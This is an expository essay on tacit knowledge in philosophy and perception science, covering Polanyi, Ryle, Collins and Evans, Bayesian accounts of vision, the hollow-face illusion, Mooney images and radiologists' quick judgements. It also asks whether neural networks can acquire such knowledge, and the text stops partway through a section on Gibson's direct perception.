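# Tacit knowledge in human perception and whether machine learning systems can acquire it

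## What tacit knowledge is and what it would mean to acquire it

Tacit knowledge guides what someone sees or does, but they do not, or cannot, state it, unlike explicit knowledge, which they can put into words, rules or formulas. Michael Polanyi (1891–1976), a physical chemist born in Budapest, named the idea. *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge*, from infed, traces his move from a chair of chemistry at Manchester to one in social sciences there, and his growing interest in how scientists come to know things. Philosophers, sociologists and linguists have since applied the term to rather different things. Machine learning researchers also use it, since a system that learns from examples comes to do things for which nobody wrote the rules.

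Polanyi's own example of tacit knowledge was recognising faces. Most people can pick out an acquaintance in a crowd at a glance, but hardly any of them can say how they do it. Any description they give will usually fit millions of other people. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) describes how the British police tried to get round this with a file of 550 slides of eyes, lips, chins and other features, from which a witness chose the closest matches to build up a likeness. The likeness served as one clue among others. Even a photograph could fail. Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who spied for the Soviet Union, hesitated over pictures of a suspected accomplice named Gold and recognised him only when he saw a film of him walking about.

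Polanyi later opened *The Tacit Dimension* with the remark that "we can know more than we can tell". Thornton (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, points out that the remark leaves open whether we cannot tell it now or can never tell it. People still argue over this question, which is separate from what tacit knowledge is and how people acquire it.

### Knowing how and knowing that

Some of the groundwork is older than Polanyi's term. In an address to the Aristotelian Society in November 1945, the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing that something is the case, such as that Paris is the capital of France, from knowing how to do something, such as cook an omelette, make a joke or play chess. He thought philosophers of the day either ignored the second kind of knowledge or tried to reduce it to the first. He attacked the view, which he called intellectualist, that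 an act is clever only because the person first considers some proposition about how to act and then follows it.

Ryle (1946), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, asks what truths a clever chess player knows that a stupid opponent does not know. Suppose the clever player passes on every rule and tactical maxim they can think of, and the opponent memorises them all. The opponent may still play stupidly, either because they don't think of the right maxim when they need it or because they don't see how it applies to the position on the board.

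The regress argument generalises this. Suppose every intelligent act needs a prior act of considering a rule. People can consider rules well or badly, so for the considering to be intelligent, the person must already have considered a further rule about which rules to consult and when. That act needs another before it, and so on, so nobody could ever begin. The same regress arises between knowing a rule and applying it. Ryle borrows a puzzle from Lewis Carroll about a pupil who understands an argument's premises and conclusion but does not see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds the premise that if these premises are true, the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts it and still does not see. Adding more premises of this sort does not help, because the pupil lacks the ability to move from premises to conclusion, and no premise amounts to that ability.

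Hertzberg (2023) gives a more everyday version in *Acting Automatically*. Following an instruction manual takes some skill, such as knowing what a screw is and how to use a screwdriver. If each of those skills needed its own manual, people would need an endless series of manuals. So people must exercise at least some skills without instructions.

The regress works only against the idea that people *consult* rules before acting. A present-day intellectualist can reply that knowing how is a standing state of grasping some proposition, with no inner act of consulting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* accepts that the regress cannot be recast as an argument against that position, but objects that anyone who brings such inner states into the dispute begs the question against Ryle. Ryle himself dismissed the suggestion that an untutored chess player knows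 the maxims "implicitly" as a shuffle, since a player might have all that implicit knowledge and still play foolishly.

Ryle thought know-how lies in the performance itself, but he didn't count every regular performance as know-how. A circus seal can be drilled to do complicated tricks, but a recruit who is trained to shoot and read maps also learns what mistakes are and how to avoid or correct them. Ryle also thought know-how could be put into words. Aristotle extracted principles of reasoning from people who could already reason, and Mrs Beeton, the Victorian cookery writer, extracted principles of cooking from people who could already cook. Such principles help beginners, but competent people mostly do without them.

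### Attending from clues to what they mean

Ryle said little about what happens when someone exercises such knowledge. Polanyi gave an account of it, and took seeing as his model for all such knowledge. Someone who recognises a face attends to the face while relying on many features they are not attending to. Polanyi called awareness of the face focal and awareness of the features subsidiary. The features work as clues, and the face is what the clues jointly mean. Writers on Polanyi call this a from–to structure, because the person attends *from* the clues *to* the face.

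The two kinds of awareness exclude each other. A batsman who looks at the bat instead of the ball misses the stroke. Anyone who says the word "table" twenty times, listening hard to the sound, will find its meaning fading and finally disappearing. Practice can also change where people feel a clue. Someone who feels their way blindfolded with a stick at first notices it jerking against their palm, but after a while they feel its far end knocking against things.

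Ordinary vision has the same structure on a larger scale. When a person moves a hand in front of their eyes, its image keeps changing in colour, shape and size, yet they see one unchanging hand. Polanyi argued in *The Logic of Tacit Inference* that the viewer integrates many shifting clues from the visual field, the eye muscles and the labyrinth of the inner ear into the sight of a single object. Adults do this almost without effort, and Polanyi held that they acquired the ability through early training.

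He drew experimental support from research on what psychologists called subception. Around 1950, Lazarus and McCleary briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon came to expect a shock when they saw a "shock syllable", but when asked which syllables these were, they got them wrong. In 1959, Hefferline and colleagues found that subjects could learn to silence an unpleasant noise with a muscle twitch too slight for them to feel. The experimenters could detect the twitch only by amplifying the muscle's electrical signal a million times. In a study by Smith and Henriksson, people saw a smiling face too briefly to identify it, then an unsmiling face for long enough to see it properly, and reported that the second face was smiling slightly.

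Polanyi read these results as demonstrations of his from–to structure. They show something more modest, as he partly conceded when he wrote that the studies should convince doubters that unspecifiable knowledge exists but had not clarified its structure. They also mix two situations. The shock syllables were visible, and anyone who learned which ones they were could observe them. Eriksen and Kuethe found that some of their subjects did work out how to avoid the shocks, and behaved differently from those who avoided them without knowing how. The twitch, however, was something subjects could not perceive at all. Polanyi called both cases tacit because he did not equate subsidiary awareness with unconsciousness. A skier racing down a slope, for example, is intensely aware of controlling every part of their body but could not state the principles that keep them upright.

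### Collins's three kinds

The sociologist Harry Collins came to the subject by studying how scientists learned to build lasers. In the 1970s he visited six of the seven British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of gas laser that American laboratories already had working. No one succeeded using written sources alone, and everyone who did succeed had learned something essential through personal contact with people who had already built one.

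Collins's later book, *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), sorts tacit knowledge into three kinds by what prevents people from putting it into words. Relational tacit knowledge could be put into words, but someone is keeping it secret or does not realise what the other person needs to hear. Much of what the laser builders passed on in person was of this kind. Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body and brain, and the standard example is balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge, such as the rules of a natural language, belongs to a society, and individuals draw on it by taking part in that society. Taber (2013), in *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, reports that Collins describes individuals as parasites on this shared knowledge and likens the links between brains in a society to the links between neurones in one brain.

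A single activity usually involves relational, somatic and collective tacit knowledge, and the three feel alike to the person doing it. Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, suggests this is why nobody had distinguished them. He thinks people could in principle make the relational and somatic kinds explicit, but not the collective kind, at least "as far as we can foresee". Henry, in *A Clinical Perspective on Tacit Knowledge and Its Varieties*, observes that Collins classifies kinds of knowledge, while Polanyi describes a process of knowing.

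Polanyi's formula for staying up on a bicycle is to steer into the fall along a curve whose radius is proportional to the square of the speed divided by the angle of lean, or r ∝ v²/α. No human rides that way. Collins remarks that a robot with fast enough reactions might, and that this aspect of cycling is therefore "not quite so tacit after all". Thornton objects that a robot's success would not change what a human cyclist knows. The objection seems fair, because showing that something could do a task by following a stated rule does not show that a particular rider does so. Thornton finds a similar slip in the laser story. Some scientists built lasers with a suitably short top lead because they were copying a design that had one, and had no idea that the length mattered. It is hard to point to anyone in the chain of copying who knew, even tacitly, about the lead.

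### A state behind the behaviour

The idea of tacit knowledge arose separately in linguistics. In the 1960s Noam Chomsky claimed that every speaker of a language knows its grammar, and also knows from birth a universal grammar that all human languages share. Speakers cannot recite these rules, and most have never encountered the technical concepts involved, so it is questionable whether they know them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* illustrates this doubt with a cyclist rounding a corner. A complicated set of equations correctly describes the cyclist's movements, but nobody concludes that the cyclist knows the equations. Grammar may likewise describe speech without being something speakers know.

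The philosopher Gareth Evans answered in 1981 that there is something further to find out. He imagined a toy language with ten names and ten predicates, which combine into a hundred sentences: *a* names John, *F* means "is bald", and so on. One speaker might have learned the meanings of the hundred sentences as a list. Another might have learned twenty separate items, one for each name and predicate, together with a principle for combining them. Ask either what any sentence means and the answers match. But they need not learn or forget in the same way. If the second speaker loses the name *a*, all ten sentences about John go at once, whereas the first can lose one and keep the other nine. Thornton's essay *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020) describes how Martin Davies added a further test, the way a speaker revises a meaning, which can separate even theories that the patterns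 of loss leave tied. (Davies later wrote down detailed conditions for crediting a neural network with tacit knowledge.)

Tacit knowledge in this tradition is an internal state that produces and explains behaviour although its holder has no access to it. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, places it between explicit knowledge and mere conformity to a rule. A program that looks up "Paris is the capital of France" in a database has explicit knowledge of that fact. A system merely conforms to a rule if its behaviour fits the rule, and the same behaviour fits many rules. For example, the behaviour of a network that sorts photographs of cats and dogs may fit "pointy ears, therefore cat" and "slitted pupils, therefore cat" equally well. To have tacit knowledge of one of these rules, the network must also contain a structure that corresponds to the rule and produces the behaviour.

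Evans did not think such states were beliefs. A rat that has fallen sick from some food will avoid it, and its "belief" that the food is poisonous consists only in that avoidance. A person who believes the same may avoid the food, keep it away from their family, or take small and growing doses to build up resistance. On Evans's account, tacit knowledge of grammar resembles the rat's state because it serves only speaking and understanding. Thornton concludes from this that it is not knowledge at all, because it has no connection with reasons, justification or the speaker's own concepts. Thomas Nagel made a similar complaint about Chomsky's universal grammar. Malik reports in *Tacit Knowing* (2021) that Nagel saw it as an innate capacity for acquiring knowledge of a language, possibly as automatic as digestion. Chomsky may never have meant much more than that. In *Chomsky, cognizing and tacit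 knowledge* (2022), the philosopher John Collins (not the sociologist Collins) argues that Chomsky always used "knowledge" in a thin sense, to mark out what linguistics studies, and that it fits neither knowing that nor knowing how.

These authors are not all describing the same thing. Ryle would have rejected Evans's inner state as one more inner rule that a speaker must consult, but Evans can answer that nobody consults the state, so no regress starts. Polanyi's skier has some feeling of the clues that keep them upright, whereas speakers have no feeling of the rules of universal grammar. The laser builder who forgot to mention a detail could mention it tomorrow, so explaining the omission requires neither a theory of perception nor a hidden grammar. If Harry Collins is right about language, a complete map of one speaker's brain would still leave out the community that settles what counts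 as speaking correctly.

### What a neural network is

A neural network is a long calculation containing adjustable numbers called *weights*. A photograph or a sentence goes in as a list of numbers. Units arranged in layers each take the numbers from the layer before, multiply each one by a weight, add up the products, apply a simple fixed function and pass the result on. The last layer's numbers are the output, such as a probability for "cat" and another for "dog". Training sets the weights, which start out more or less random. For each batch of examples, the training program measures how far the network's output is from the right answer, works out which slight change to each weight would have reduced the error, and makes that change. Large networks have billions of weights, and the program repeats this step a great many times.

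What the network has learned is then in its weights. It has no separate store of rules to look up, which is why Budding denies that it has explicit knowledge of them. Each weight generally helps to process many different inputs, and each thing the network learns is spread across many weights, so an engineer could print out every weight and still not understand what the network had learned. The network is in this way like a cyclist who cannot explain cycling, but being unable to explain a skill is, on its own, very little evidence of tacit knowledge. Collins gives the example of a sieve, which sorts stones better than a person does and cannot explain how, though hardly anyone would say it has knowledge.

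In older training methods, people labelled each example with the right answer. Self-supervised learning takes the answers from the data. The training program hides part of an input and adjusts the network to predict what is missing. A language model is a network trained mainly to predict text, in units called tokens, which may be words or fragments of words. Given "The Eiffel Tower is in", it should assign a high probability to "Paris". The same method works on images with patches blanked out and on video that stops before the next frame. Nobody tells the network about grammar, geography or the solidity of objects. If it learns any of these, it does so because they help it predict, and sometimes other patterns in the data help just as well. Budding cites an image classifier, examined by Lapuschkin and colleagues in 2019, that recognised horses very successfully by detecting a watermark that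 happened to appear on the horse pictures in its dataset.

### Three standards for acquiring it

Whether a network like this can acquire tacit knowledge depends on what one asks of it, and the traditions above ask for different things.

The least demanding standard is the performance standard, under which a system has acquired the knowledge if it performs as the people who hold it do. People ordinarily judge one another this way. A parent says that a child knows how to ride a bicycle once the child rides it. One good test score is not enough to meet this standard. A system that knew Gold's face would have to pick him out in poor light, after he had grown a beard, and in a film of him walking. If Ryle's recruit is the model, it would also have to notice and correct its own mistakes. The horse classifier did well on pictures from its own dataset but would probably have failed on pictures of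 horses without a watermark. Testing performance can reveal that failure, but only if someone thinks of the right test.

Evans and Davies ask for more than performance. Under their structure standard, the system must contain the kind of structure that explains the performance. Testing this means interfering with the system as well as watching it. If some component carries what a face-recognition network has learned about Gold, then after that component is damaged, the network should no longer recognize him from any angle but should still recognize other people. A network that had only stored a thousand photographs of him would lose them one at a time. A tired speaker who garbles a sentence fails on performance but still has the grammar, so the structure standard is not just a stricter version of the performance standard. Applying it also requires deciding how closely the structure must resemble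 a human one. Budding asks only that it match the pattern in the task, but someone interested in whether machines see as people do might reasonably want it to rely on the same clues.

Collins's work suggests a practice standard, on which acquiring tacit knowledge means belonging to the practice that gives the performance its sense. He denies that animals and machines know anything, however well they do the task, because they do not share human social and intentional life. Fuchs, watching the film, was identifying an accomplice, an act that depends on the existence of secrets, police and trials. A program might match the same face with fewer errors without identifying an accomplice. It is hard to say what would count as meeting this standard. If belonging to a practice means responding as members do, over years and in situations nobody planned, the standard is a very long performance test,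 but if it requires being human, no experiment on a machine would be relevant.

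## The view that seeing relies on knowledge the senses do not supply

The claim that people see by means of tacit knowledge assumes that seeing requires knowledge. Many psychologists since the nineteenth century have thought that it does. On their view, the light that reaches the eyes is not enough to determine what is out there, so viewers also rely, without noticing, on background understanding. This includes whatever they bring to a scene beyond the present sensory input, whether learned or inborn.

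### One image, many scenes

The argument for this view starts from geometry. Depth is lost when the eye projects a three-dimensional scene onto the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. The height of an object's image depends on the ratio of the object's height to its distance, so a man 1.8 metres tall standing 50 metres away casts an image as tall as that of an 18-centimetre doll 5 metres away. Outlines are also ambiguous, since a rectangular window seen from an angle casts a trapezoid on the retina, as does a real trapezoid seen face on.

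Brightness is ambiguous in the same way. The light that a matt surface sends to the eye is roughly the light falling on it multiplied by the fraction it reflects. A surface that reflects 30% of 100 units of light sends back 30 units, and so does one that reflects 60% of 50 units. Kerrigan and Adams (2013), in *Learning different light prior distributions for different contexts*, point out that infinitely many combinations of lighting, shape and surface could produce any given image.

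An inverse problem involves working out a cause from an effect that several causes could have produced. Graphics programs routinely compute the single image that a known scene produces, but many scenes could produce the same image, so recovering the scene requires additional information. Two eyes and a moving head narrow the choice, and the American psychologist James Gibson thought that viewers need no stored knowledge at all, but most people can look at a photograph with one eye shut and still see one definite scene. Gregory (1997), in *Knowledge in perception and illusion*, adds that the eyes cannot signal many of the properties that matter most to an animal, such as whether a thing is hard, heavy, hot or poisonous.

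### From unconscious inference to perceptual hypotheses

The German physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz (1821–1894) gave the view its classic form in his *Handbook of Physiological Optics* (1856–1867, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hermann von Helmholtz*). He recalled walking past a church tower in Potsdam as a small boy, mistaking the people on it for dolls, and asking his mother to reach up and get them. He had judged the ratio of their height to their distance correctly, but thought they were closer than they were. Helmholtz thought that adults judge the distance better by making an *unconscious inference* based on what has usually caused such sensations in the past.

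Helmholtz had a second reason for thinking that sensations need interpreting. His teacher Johannes Müller held that a nerve produces the same kind of sensation whatever stimulates it, which is why pressing on a closed eye makes a person see light. If the person presses at the outer corner, the glow appears near the nose, because light that strikes the outer side of the retina has nearly always come from the nose side. The person sees it there even though they know their own finger is causing it. Gigerenzer (2012), in *Unconscious Inferences*, calls such inferences "smart bets". They are bets on the most common cause of a sensation, so they usually succeed but go wrong in unusual conditions.

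Richard Gregory, a psychologist at Bristol, compared perceptions to scientific hypotheses because both go beyond the data and make predictions. Someone who sees a table expects it to have a far side and to feel hard. He thought that perception also predicts ahead in time, since nerve signals take time to arrive and a viewer who relied on them alone would always see the past. He distinguished knowledge about particular kinds of object, such as the fact that faces stick out, from general rules that apply to any scene, such as the rules of perspective.

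Gregory also argued that the knowledge used in seeing is largely separate from what the viewer believes. Seeing has to work in a fraction of a second, whereas people can take years to make up their minds. Anyone who saw only what they believed possible would also miss the unusual, which could be dangerous. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science similarly describes visual inferences as too fast to reach awareness, and conscious thought as able to examine the result but not to change how vision produced it. If so, this knowledge is tacit in a strong sense, because a person may be able to state and believe the opposite and still see as before.

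In *The Logic of Perception* (1983), the American psychologist Irvin Rock took the comparison between perception and reasoning furthest. He held that viewers settle on an interpretation that accounts for the whole image and reject any that would make it a coincidence. For example, when two edges meet at a point in an image, people see a corner, even though the edges could belong to objects at different distances that happen to line up from where the viewer is standing.

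Describing seeing as inference does not have to lead to Ryle's regress, because viewers do not consult a principle about coincidences, just as Evans's speakers do not consult their grammar.

### Bayes' rule and a shaded disc

Gregory's hypotheses came without numbers. Since then psychologists have used probability theory to say how much a viewer's background understanding should count against the evidence of their eyes. Colombo (2017), in *Bayesian cognitive science, predictive brains, and the nativism debate*, sets out the standard form. Let *h* be a hypothesis about the scene and *d* the image. The *prior*, P(*h*), is how probable the viewer takes *h* to be before the image arrives. The *likelihood*, P(*d* | *h*), is how probable that image would be if *h* were true. Bayes' rule gives the *posterior*, the probability of *h* once the image is in:

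P(*h* | *d*) = P(*d* | *h*) × P(*h*) ÷ the sum of the same product over all the hypotheses

A grey disc that is brighter at the top and darker at the bottom could be a bump lit from above or a dent lit from below. Suppose the viewer takes bumps and dents to be equally likely and gives light from above a prior of 0.9. Before looking, the viewer has four possible combinations of shape and lighting to consider.

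| Shape | Light | Prior probability | Disc looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bump | Above | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | Bright at the top |
| Bump | Below | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | Bright at the bottom |
| Dent | Above | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | Bright at the bottom |
| Dent | Below | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | Bright at the top |

The disc is bright at the top, so only the first and last rows fit the image. The probability of a bump is 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9. If experience lowers the prior for light from above to 0.4 and the image stays the same, the two rows become 0.20 for the bump and 0.30 for the dent, which gives the dent a probability of 0.6. If the viewer also expects most things to bulge outwards, and gives bumps a prior of 0.7, the bump is again more probable, at about 0.61.

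The rule gives only the probability of each shape, so it does not determine what someone sees when the probability of a bump is 0.9. They might always see a bump because it is the more probable shape, or they might see one nine times out of ten. Researchers have built models of both kinds.

*Predictive processing* is a proposal about the machinery in the brain, which Bayes' rule does not describe. According to it, higher stages of the visual system send predictions to lower stages, which send back the mismatch between prediction and input. The higher stages then revise their predictions until little mismatch remains. Mismatch counts for more when the signal is clear than when it is noisy. Proponents apply the same scheme to the other senses. *Accounting for the phenomenology and varieties of auditory verbal hallucination* gives the example of the McGurk effect, in which people who watch a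 mouth saying "ga" while a loudspeaker plays "ba" hear something in between, "da". The fact that people's judgements fit Bayes' rule does not establish that the brain works this way, because a viewer might merely conform to the rule, in Budding's sense, with nothing in the brain that corresponds to it.

### Retraining the assumption about light

If people assume that light comes from above, changing that assumption should change the shapes they see. Adams, Graf and Ernst (2004) tested this with touch in *Re-learning the light source prior*. Adults judged whether shaded discs were bumps or dents, at first as though the light were roughly overhead. They then felt the objects while looking at them, and the experimenters had arranged the felt shapes to fit a light 30 degrees to one side or the other. When participants judged by sight alone again, the light direction they assumed had shifted significantly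 towards the trained side, and some discs that had looked like bumps now looked like dents, or the reverse. The change carried over to a task they had not practised, judging which side of an object was lighter.

A follow-up study, *Efficient Visual Recalibration from Either Visual or Haptic Feedback* (Adams, Kerrigan and Graf, 2010), helps explain what drives the change. Participants made 192 judgements of discs at 24 orientations, which let the experimenters work out each person's assumed light direction, and then alternated training and testing for about three hours. Eleven people who trained by touch showed a shift in the first session, and some of it remained days later, despite ordinary lighting in between. Another eleven, who had touch and also saw the objects in stereoscopic depth throughout training, learned much less despite having more information. A further ten had no touch and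 saw the depth only now and then, often after they had formed an impression of the shape, but they learned as much as the touch group. Adams and colleagues conclude that people revise their assumption about light direction when they discover that they have just seen something wrongly, which the paper calls an "oops" factor.

So the assumption that light comes from above can be measured, and a few hours of experience can change it, whether or not people are born with it. It is harder to say how far the change extends. When Champion and Adams gave people similar training in *Modification of the convexity prior but not the light-from-above prior*, the assumed direction of light shifted when participants judged shapes but not when they searched for an odd disc among others. Some researchers doubt that feedback by touch changes priors at all. *Visual Effects of Haptic Feedback Are Large but Local*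 reports that touching a surface greatly altered how it looked, but only near the finger and only for a time. The shifts in assumed light direction that lasted for days count against that doubt, although Adams and colleagues suspect that their participants had learned a rule for the laboratory and kept their old one for everywhere else.

The prior is also rather weak. In an experiment by Morgenstern and colleagues that Colombo describes, shadows that participants could barely see were enough to override it. People seem to rely on it when a picture contains almost no information about the lighting, and real scenes usually contain a good deal.

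### Two-tone images

A Mooney image is a picture in pure black and white, named after the psychologist who coloured the first ones by hand in the 1950s. Researchers now make them by blurring a grey photograph, then turning every pixel above a certain brightness white and the rest black. The result often looks like scattered blotches, because viewers cannot tell the outlines of objects from the edges of shadows. Once viewers have seen the original photograph, they can plainly see a dog or a face in the blotches. *Neural dynamics of visual ambiguity resolution by perceptual prior* describes the effect as lasting for days, months or even a lifetime. Since the picture is the same before and after, the difference must lie in the viewer.

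Seeing the original photograph can make a two-tone image much easier to recognise. In *Single-neuron encoding of rapidly learned visual information reshapes human perception*, Armendariz, Blumberg and colleagues (2025) tested 13 epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. The patients recognised 4% of the two-tone images at first and 83% after seeing the originals, usually once or twice. They recognised 93% of the photographs themselves. The electrodes recorded 1,104 individual neurons in visual areas at the back of the brain and in areas further forward that are important for memory. After learning, the neurons' responses to a two-tone image became more like their responses to the photograph.

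However, knowledge can help people interpret the evidence left in an image but cannot replace what is missing. In *MooneyMaker*, Reining, Matthies and colleagues (2026) showed 30 students two-tone versions of 54 photographs for 1.5 seconds each. The students typed what they saw before and after watching each picture fade into its original and back. Their answers improved for every method of making the images. They improved most for images in which software had deliberately disrupted the edges, but even then the students did worse on those images than they had on the others at the start.

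In a 2026 experiment that NYU Langone describes, rotating or moving the images weakened the effect of seeing the photograph, but changing their size did not. The researchers concluded that viewers store something like a visual pattern, not an abstract idea such as a breed of dog, and they traced the stored patterns to the high-level visual cortex. Words can also help. In *Effects of meaningfulness on perception*, participants learned to recognise two-tone images from instructions such as "Please look for CAKE". Sometimes people recognise images without help, perhaps from a general familiarity with how things look. The images selected for *Insight predicts subsequent memory via cortical representational change and hippocampal activity* had an average solution rate of 56%, with a response time of about six seconds.

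The closest link to tacit knowledge comes from people with impaired memory. Squire, Frascino and colleagues, in *One-trial perceptual learning in the absence of conscious remembering*, gave such patients the same sort of task. According to UC San Diego's *Blanks for the Memory*, the patients identified the degraded images as well as healthy volunteers did but were severely impaired at remembering them. They could use what they had learned from the photograph without remembering the pictures. They also learned without the memory structures of the medial temporal lobe, which fits the conclusion Armendariz and colleagues drew from the timing of neural responses.

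Mooney images are the strongest single demonstration that knowledge can alter what someone sees. But they contain very little visual information, and researchers chose them because people cannot make them out unaided, whereas someone crossing a street can use colour, texture and movement.

### The hollow mask

The inside of a mask is a solid object, but people who look at it with both eyes, in good light and from a couple of metres away, see an ordinary face sticking out towards them. The difference between the two eyes' views indicates that the mask is hollow, and shading and shadow may too. The viewer may also know that it is hollow, and may have just put a hand in it. If the mask turns, the face appears to turn the other way. Gregory took the illusion to show how strongly knowledge of faces can weigh against signals from the eyes.

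Bayes' rule can express this contest in numbers, although the ones here are invented. Suppose a viewer takes a convex face to be a million times as likely as a hollow one, and the signals from the two eyes are a thousand times as likely if the face is hollow. Multiplying the odds makes the convex face a thousand times as likely as the hollow one. The difference between the two eyes' views grows roughly with the inverse square of the distance, so the evidence for a hollow face gets stronger as the viewer approaches. At around a metre, the face switches to looking hollow. Koessler and Hill (2015), in *Pinhole Viewing Strengthens the Hollow-Face Illusion*, weakened the evidence by having people look through pinholes, which reduce the blur that serves as a cue to distance. This made people more likely to see the false convex face.

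It is less certain whether the knowledge involved is about faces. *The turn of the dice* weighs Gregory's explanation against the possibility that people simply expect most things to bulge outwards. People are more likely to see a hollow face as convex when it is upright than when it is upside down, which supports Gregory's explanation. But they also see hollow moulds of other objects as convex, including objects they have never seen before, which supports the alternative. Hill and Johnston (2007), in *The hollow-face illusion*, concluded from a series of experiments that a general preference for convex shapes produces the illusion, and that a familiar object with its usual orientation, shading and colouring greatly strengthens it.

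The illusion does not affect all of the visual system equally either. Króliczak, Heard, Goodale and Gregory stuck small targets to a hollow mask and had people flick at them quickly with a finger. The Brain and Mind Institute reports that participants' hands went to the targets' true positions, although they saw the targets on a protruding face. The illusion partly affects eye movements. Grosjean, Rinkenauer and Jainta (2012), in *Where Do the Eyes Really Go in the Hollow-Face Illusion?*, found that the eyes turn inwards or outwards to suit the depth the person sees, but later than for a real convex face and only about half as far. Information about the true shape evidently reaches the brain and guides some actions, even while people see something else.

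A more general worry about such explanations is that anyone who has seen the illusion can propose a prior strong enough to produce it. The light experiments are more convincing because the experimenters measured the prior, changed it and then checked what people saw. *Learning what to expect (in visual perception)* (Seriès and Seitz, 2013) lists as an open question how an individual's priors compare with the real statistics of the scenes around them. Until someone has measured both for faces, the million-to-one figure in the calculation above only restates the result.

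### Colour and the dress

A white shirt looks white both at noon and under a yellowish bulb, although it sends quite different light to the eye. This effect, called colour constancy, involves an inverse problem of the same form as brightness, because the light reaching the eye mixes the colours of the surface and the illumination, and the viewer has to separate them.

People usually separate the color of a surface from the color of the light in much the same way. In February 2015, however, somebody posted a badly lit photograph of a lace dress online, and people all over the world disagreed about its colors. Some saw white and gold, while others saw blue and black, the dress's real colors. *Blue-Black or White-Gold?* gives the explanation that most vision scientists offered. Viewers who take the light to be bluish discount the blue in the image and see a white dress, while those who take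 it to be yellowish discount the yellow and see a blue one. Hardly anyone was aware of making any assumption about the light.

Two pieces of evidence support this. Hesslinger and Carbon (2016), in *#TheDress*, tested 24 people from each camp and found that they disagreed less when the experimenters scrambled the photograph, which removed much of the information about the lighting. In a questionnaire study by Martinovic (2019), *Dressing Up for a BBQ on a Blurry Street*, people who saw white and gold were more likely to say that light was coming from behind the dress. But they may have worked out where the light was from the colours they saw. *Explaining #theShoe based on the optimal color hypothesis* lists other differences between the two camps, including pupil size and the density of a yellow pigment in the eye, neither of which is knowledge. The dress shows that one image can support two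 stable perceptions, but it does not establish that people's past experience of light decides which one they get.

A better case for learned knowledge affecting colour perception comes from fruit, whose colours people have to learn. Hansen and colleagues (2006), in *Memory Modulates Color Appearance*, asked people to adjust the colour of pictures of fruit until they looked grey. To make a banana look grey, people had to turn it slightly blue, as if they still saw some yellow in it. The average effect was about 8%, which is small but several times the smallest difference people can detect.

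### Half a second with a mammogram

Almost everyone knows what bananas and faces look like, but radiologists have background knowledge that other people lack. They often say that a mammogram (a breast X-ray) looks bad before they have found anything wrong with it. *A half second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases* (Evans, Haygood and colleagues, 2016) tested these hunches. Experienced radiologists saw each image for half a second, rated how likely they would be to call the patient back, and marked on an outline where they thought the abnormality was.

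The researchers scored the ratings with d′, which measures, in standard deviations, how far apart the abnormal and normal images lie for the viewer. Guessing gives a score of 0. The radiologists scored 1.14 on pairs of breasts from the same woman, enough to sort about 72% of an evenly mixed set correctly. BWH Bulletin's *Radiologists Detect Breast Cancer in ‘Blink of an Eye’* (2016) puts their success at about 75%. But they did no better than chance when they marked where the abnormality was.

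One possible reason is that the sign is not in any one place. The radiologists scored 0.59 when they compared normal breasts with the apparently healthy breast of a woman who had cancer in the other one. They scored between 0.33 and 0.40 on small patches of tumour-free tissue, each about an eighth of a breast. The researchers estimated that eight independent patches of that strength would add up to a score of between 0.9 and 1.2 for a whole breast, about what the radiologists achieved. The radiologists did almost as well as usual when they saw only the fine detail of an image (0.97) and much worse when they saw a blurred version (0.26). Their ratings did not follow breast density, the obvious simple cue. *Radiologists can detect the ‘gist’ of breast cancer* (Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues, 2018) reports that 23 radiologists could even detect something in mammograms that showed no visible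 sign of cancer but came from women who later developed it.

This ability depends on training. In earlier work by Evans and colleagues, people who were not radiologists performed at chance. Raat, Farr and colleagues (2021), in *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse*, also found that radiologists beat untrained viewers, and that unlimited viewing time brought no consistent improvement over half a second. But radiologists' hunches are unreliable. In *Reliability of radiologists’ first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram*, 39 radiologists rated the same images twice, and only 13 were consistent enough to meet the usual minimum standard for reliability. They agreed with one another even less. Averages over many images and readers can show that radiologists as a group know something, although any one hunch may be worth little.

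It is also debatable whether the senses supply this knowledge. A two-tone image lacks the information about which edges matter, but the texture in the mammogram is there for anyone to see, and *Computer-extracted global radiomic features can predict the radiologists’ first impression* describes software that predicts radiologists' hunches from measurements of the image. Perhaps training teaches radiologists to notice, without inference, something that other people overlook. A defender of inference can reply that the image does not show that such texture goes with cancer, which radiologists could have learned only from other patients' images.

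## The view that the senses supply enough

James Gibson (1904–1979), the American psychologist who denied that seeing needs stored knowledge, thought the inverse problem came from the way his colleagues studied vision. They showed people pictures, or had them look with one motionless eye. A still image is ambiguous, but animals rarely have to rely on one. The light reaching their eyes changes as they turn their heads and walk about. In two books, published in 1966 and 1979, Gibson argued that these changes leave little for the viewer to work out. In Braund's (2008) summary of the theory, the environment contains all the information needed to specify its properties, so perceiving them means detecting that information.

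Gibson called this *direct perception*, because neither memory nor inference comes between the viewer and the scene. He thought the organ of vision was two mobile eyes in a head that turns, on a body that moves, rather than the retina. The visual system "picks up" *invariants*, his term for features of the light that stay constant while the viewer moves. He even thought people directly see what things offer them, for instance that a fruit is edible or that a rock would make a weapon. He called these possibilities *affordances*.

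### Steering, braking and catching

Gibson's best examples involve movement. According to *Gibson's Ecological View of Psychology*, he started from the problem of how pilots land. As a plane comes down, everything in view streams outwards from the point it is heading for. The same happens to someone walking down a street at 1.5 metres per second. A lamp-post 10 metres ahead and 1 metre to the right of their path drifts rightwards at just under one degree per second, and at more than three degrees per second once it is 5 metres ahead. Only the point they are walking towards stays still. A walker can use this streaming, called *optic flow*, to find their heading without knowing how big or how far away anything is. Finding it is harder if they turn their eyes to follow a passing cyclist, because the eye movement adds motion to the image that the visual system has to separate from the rest.

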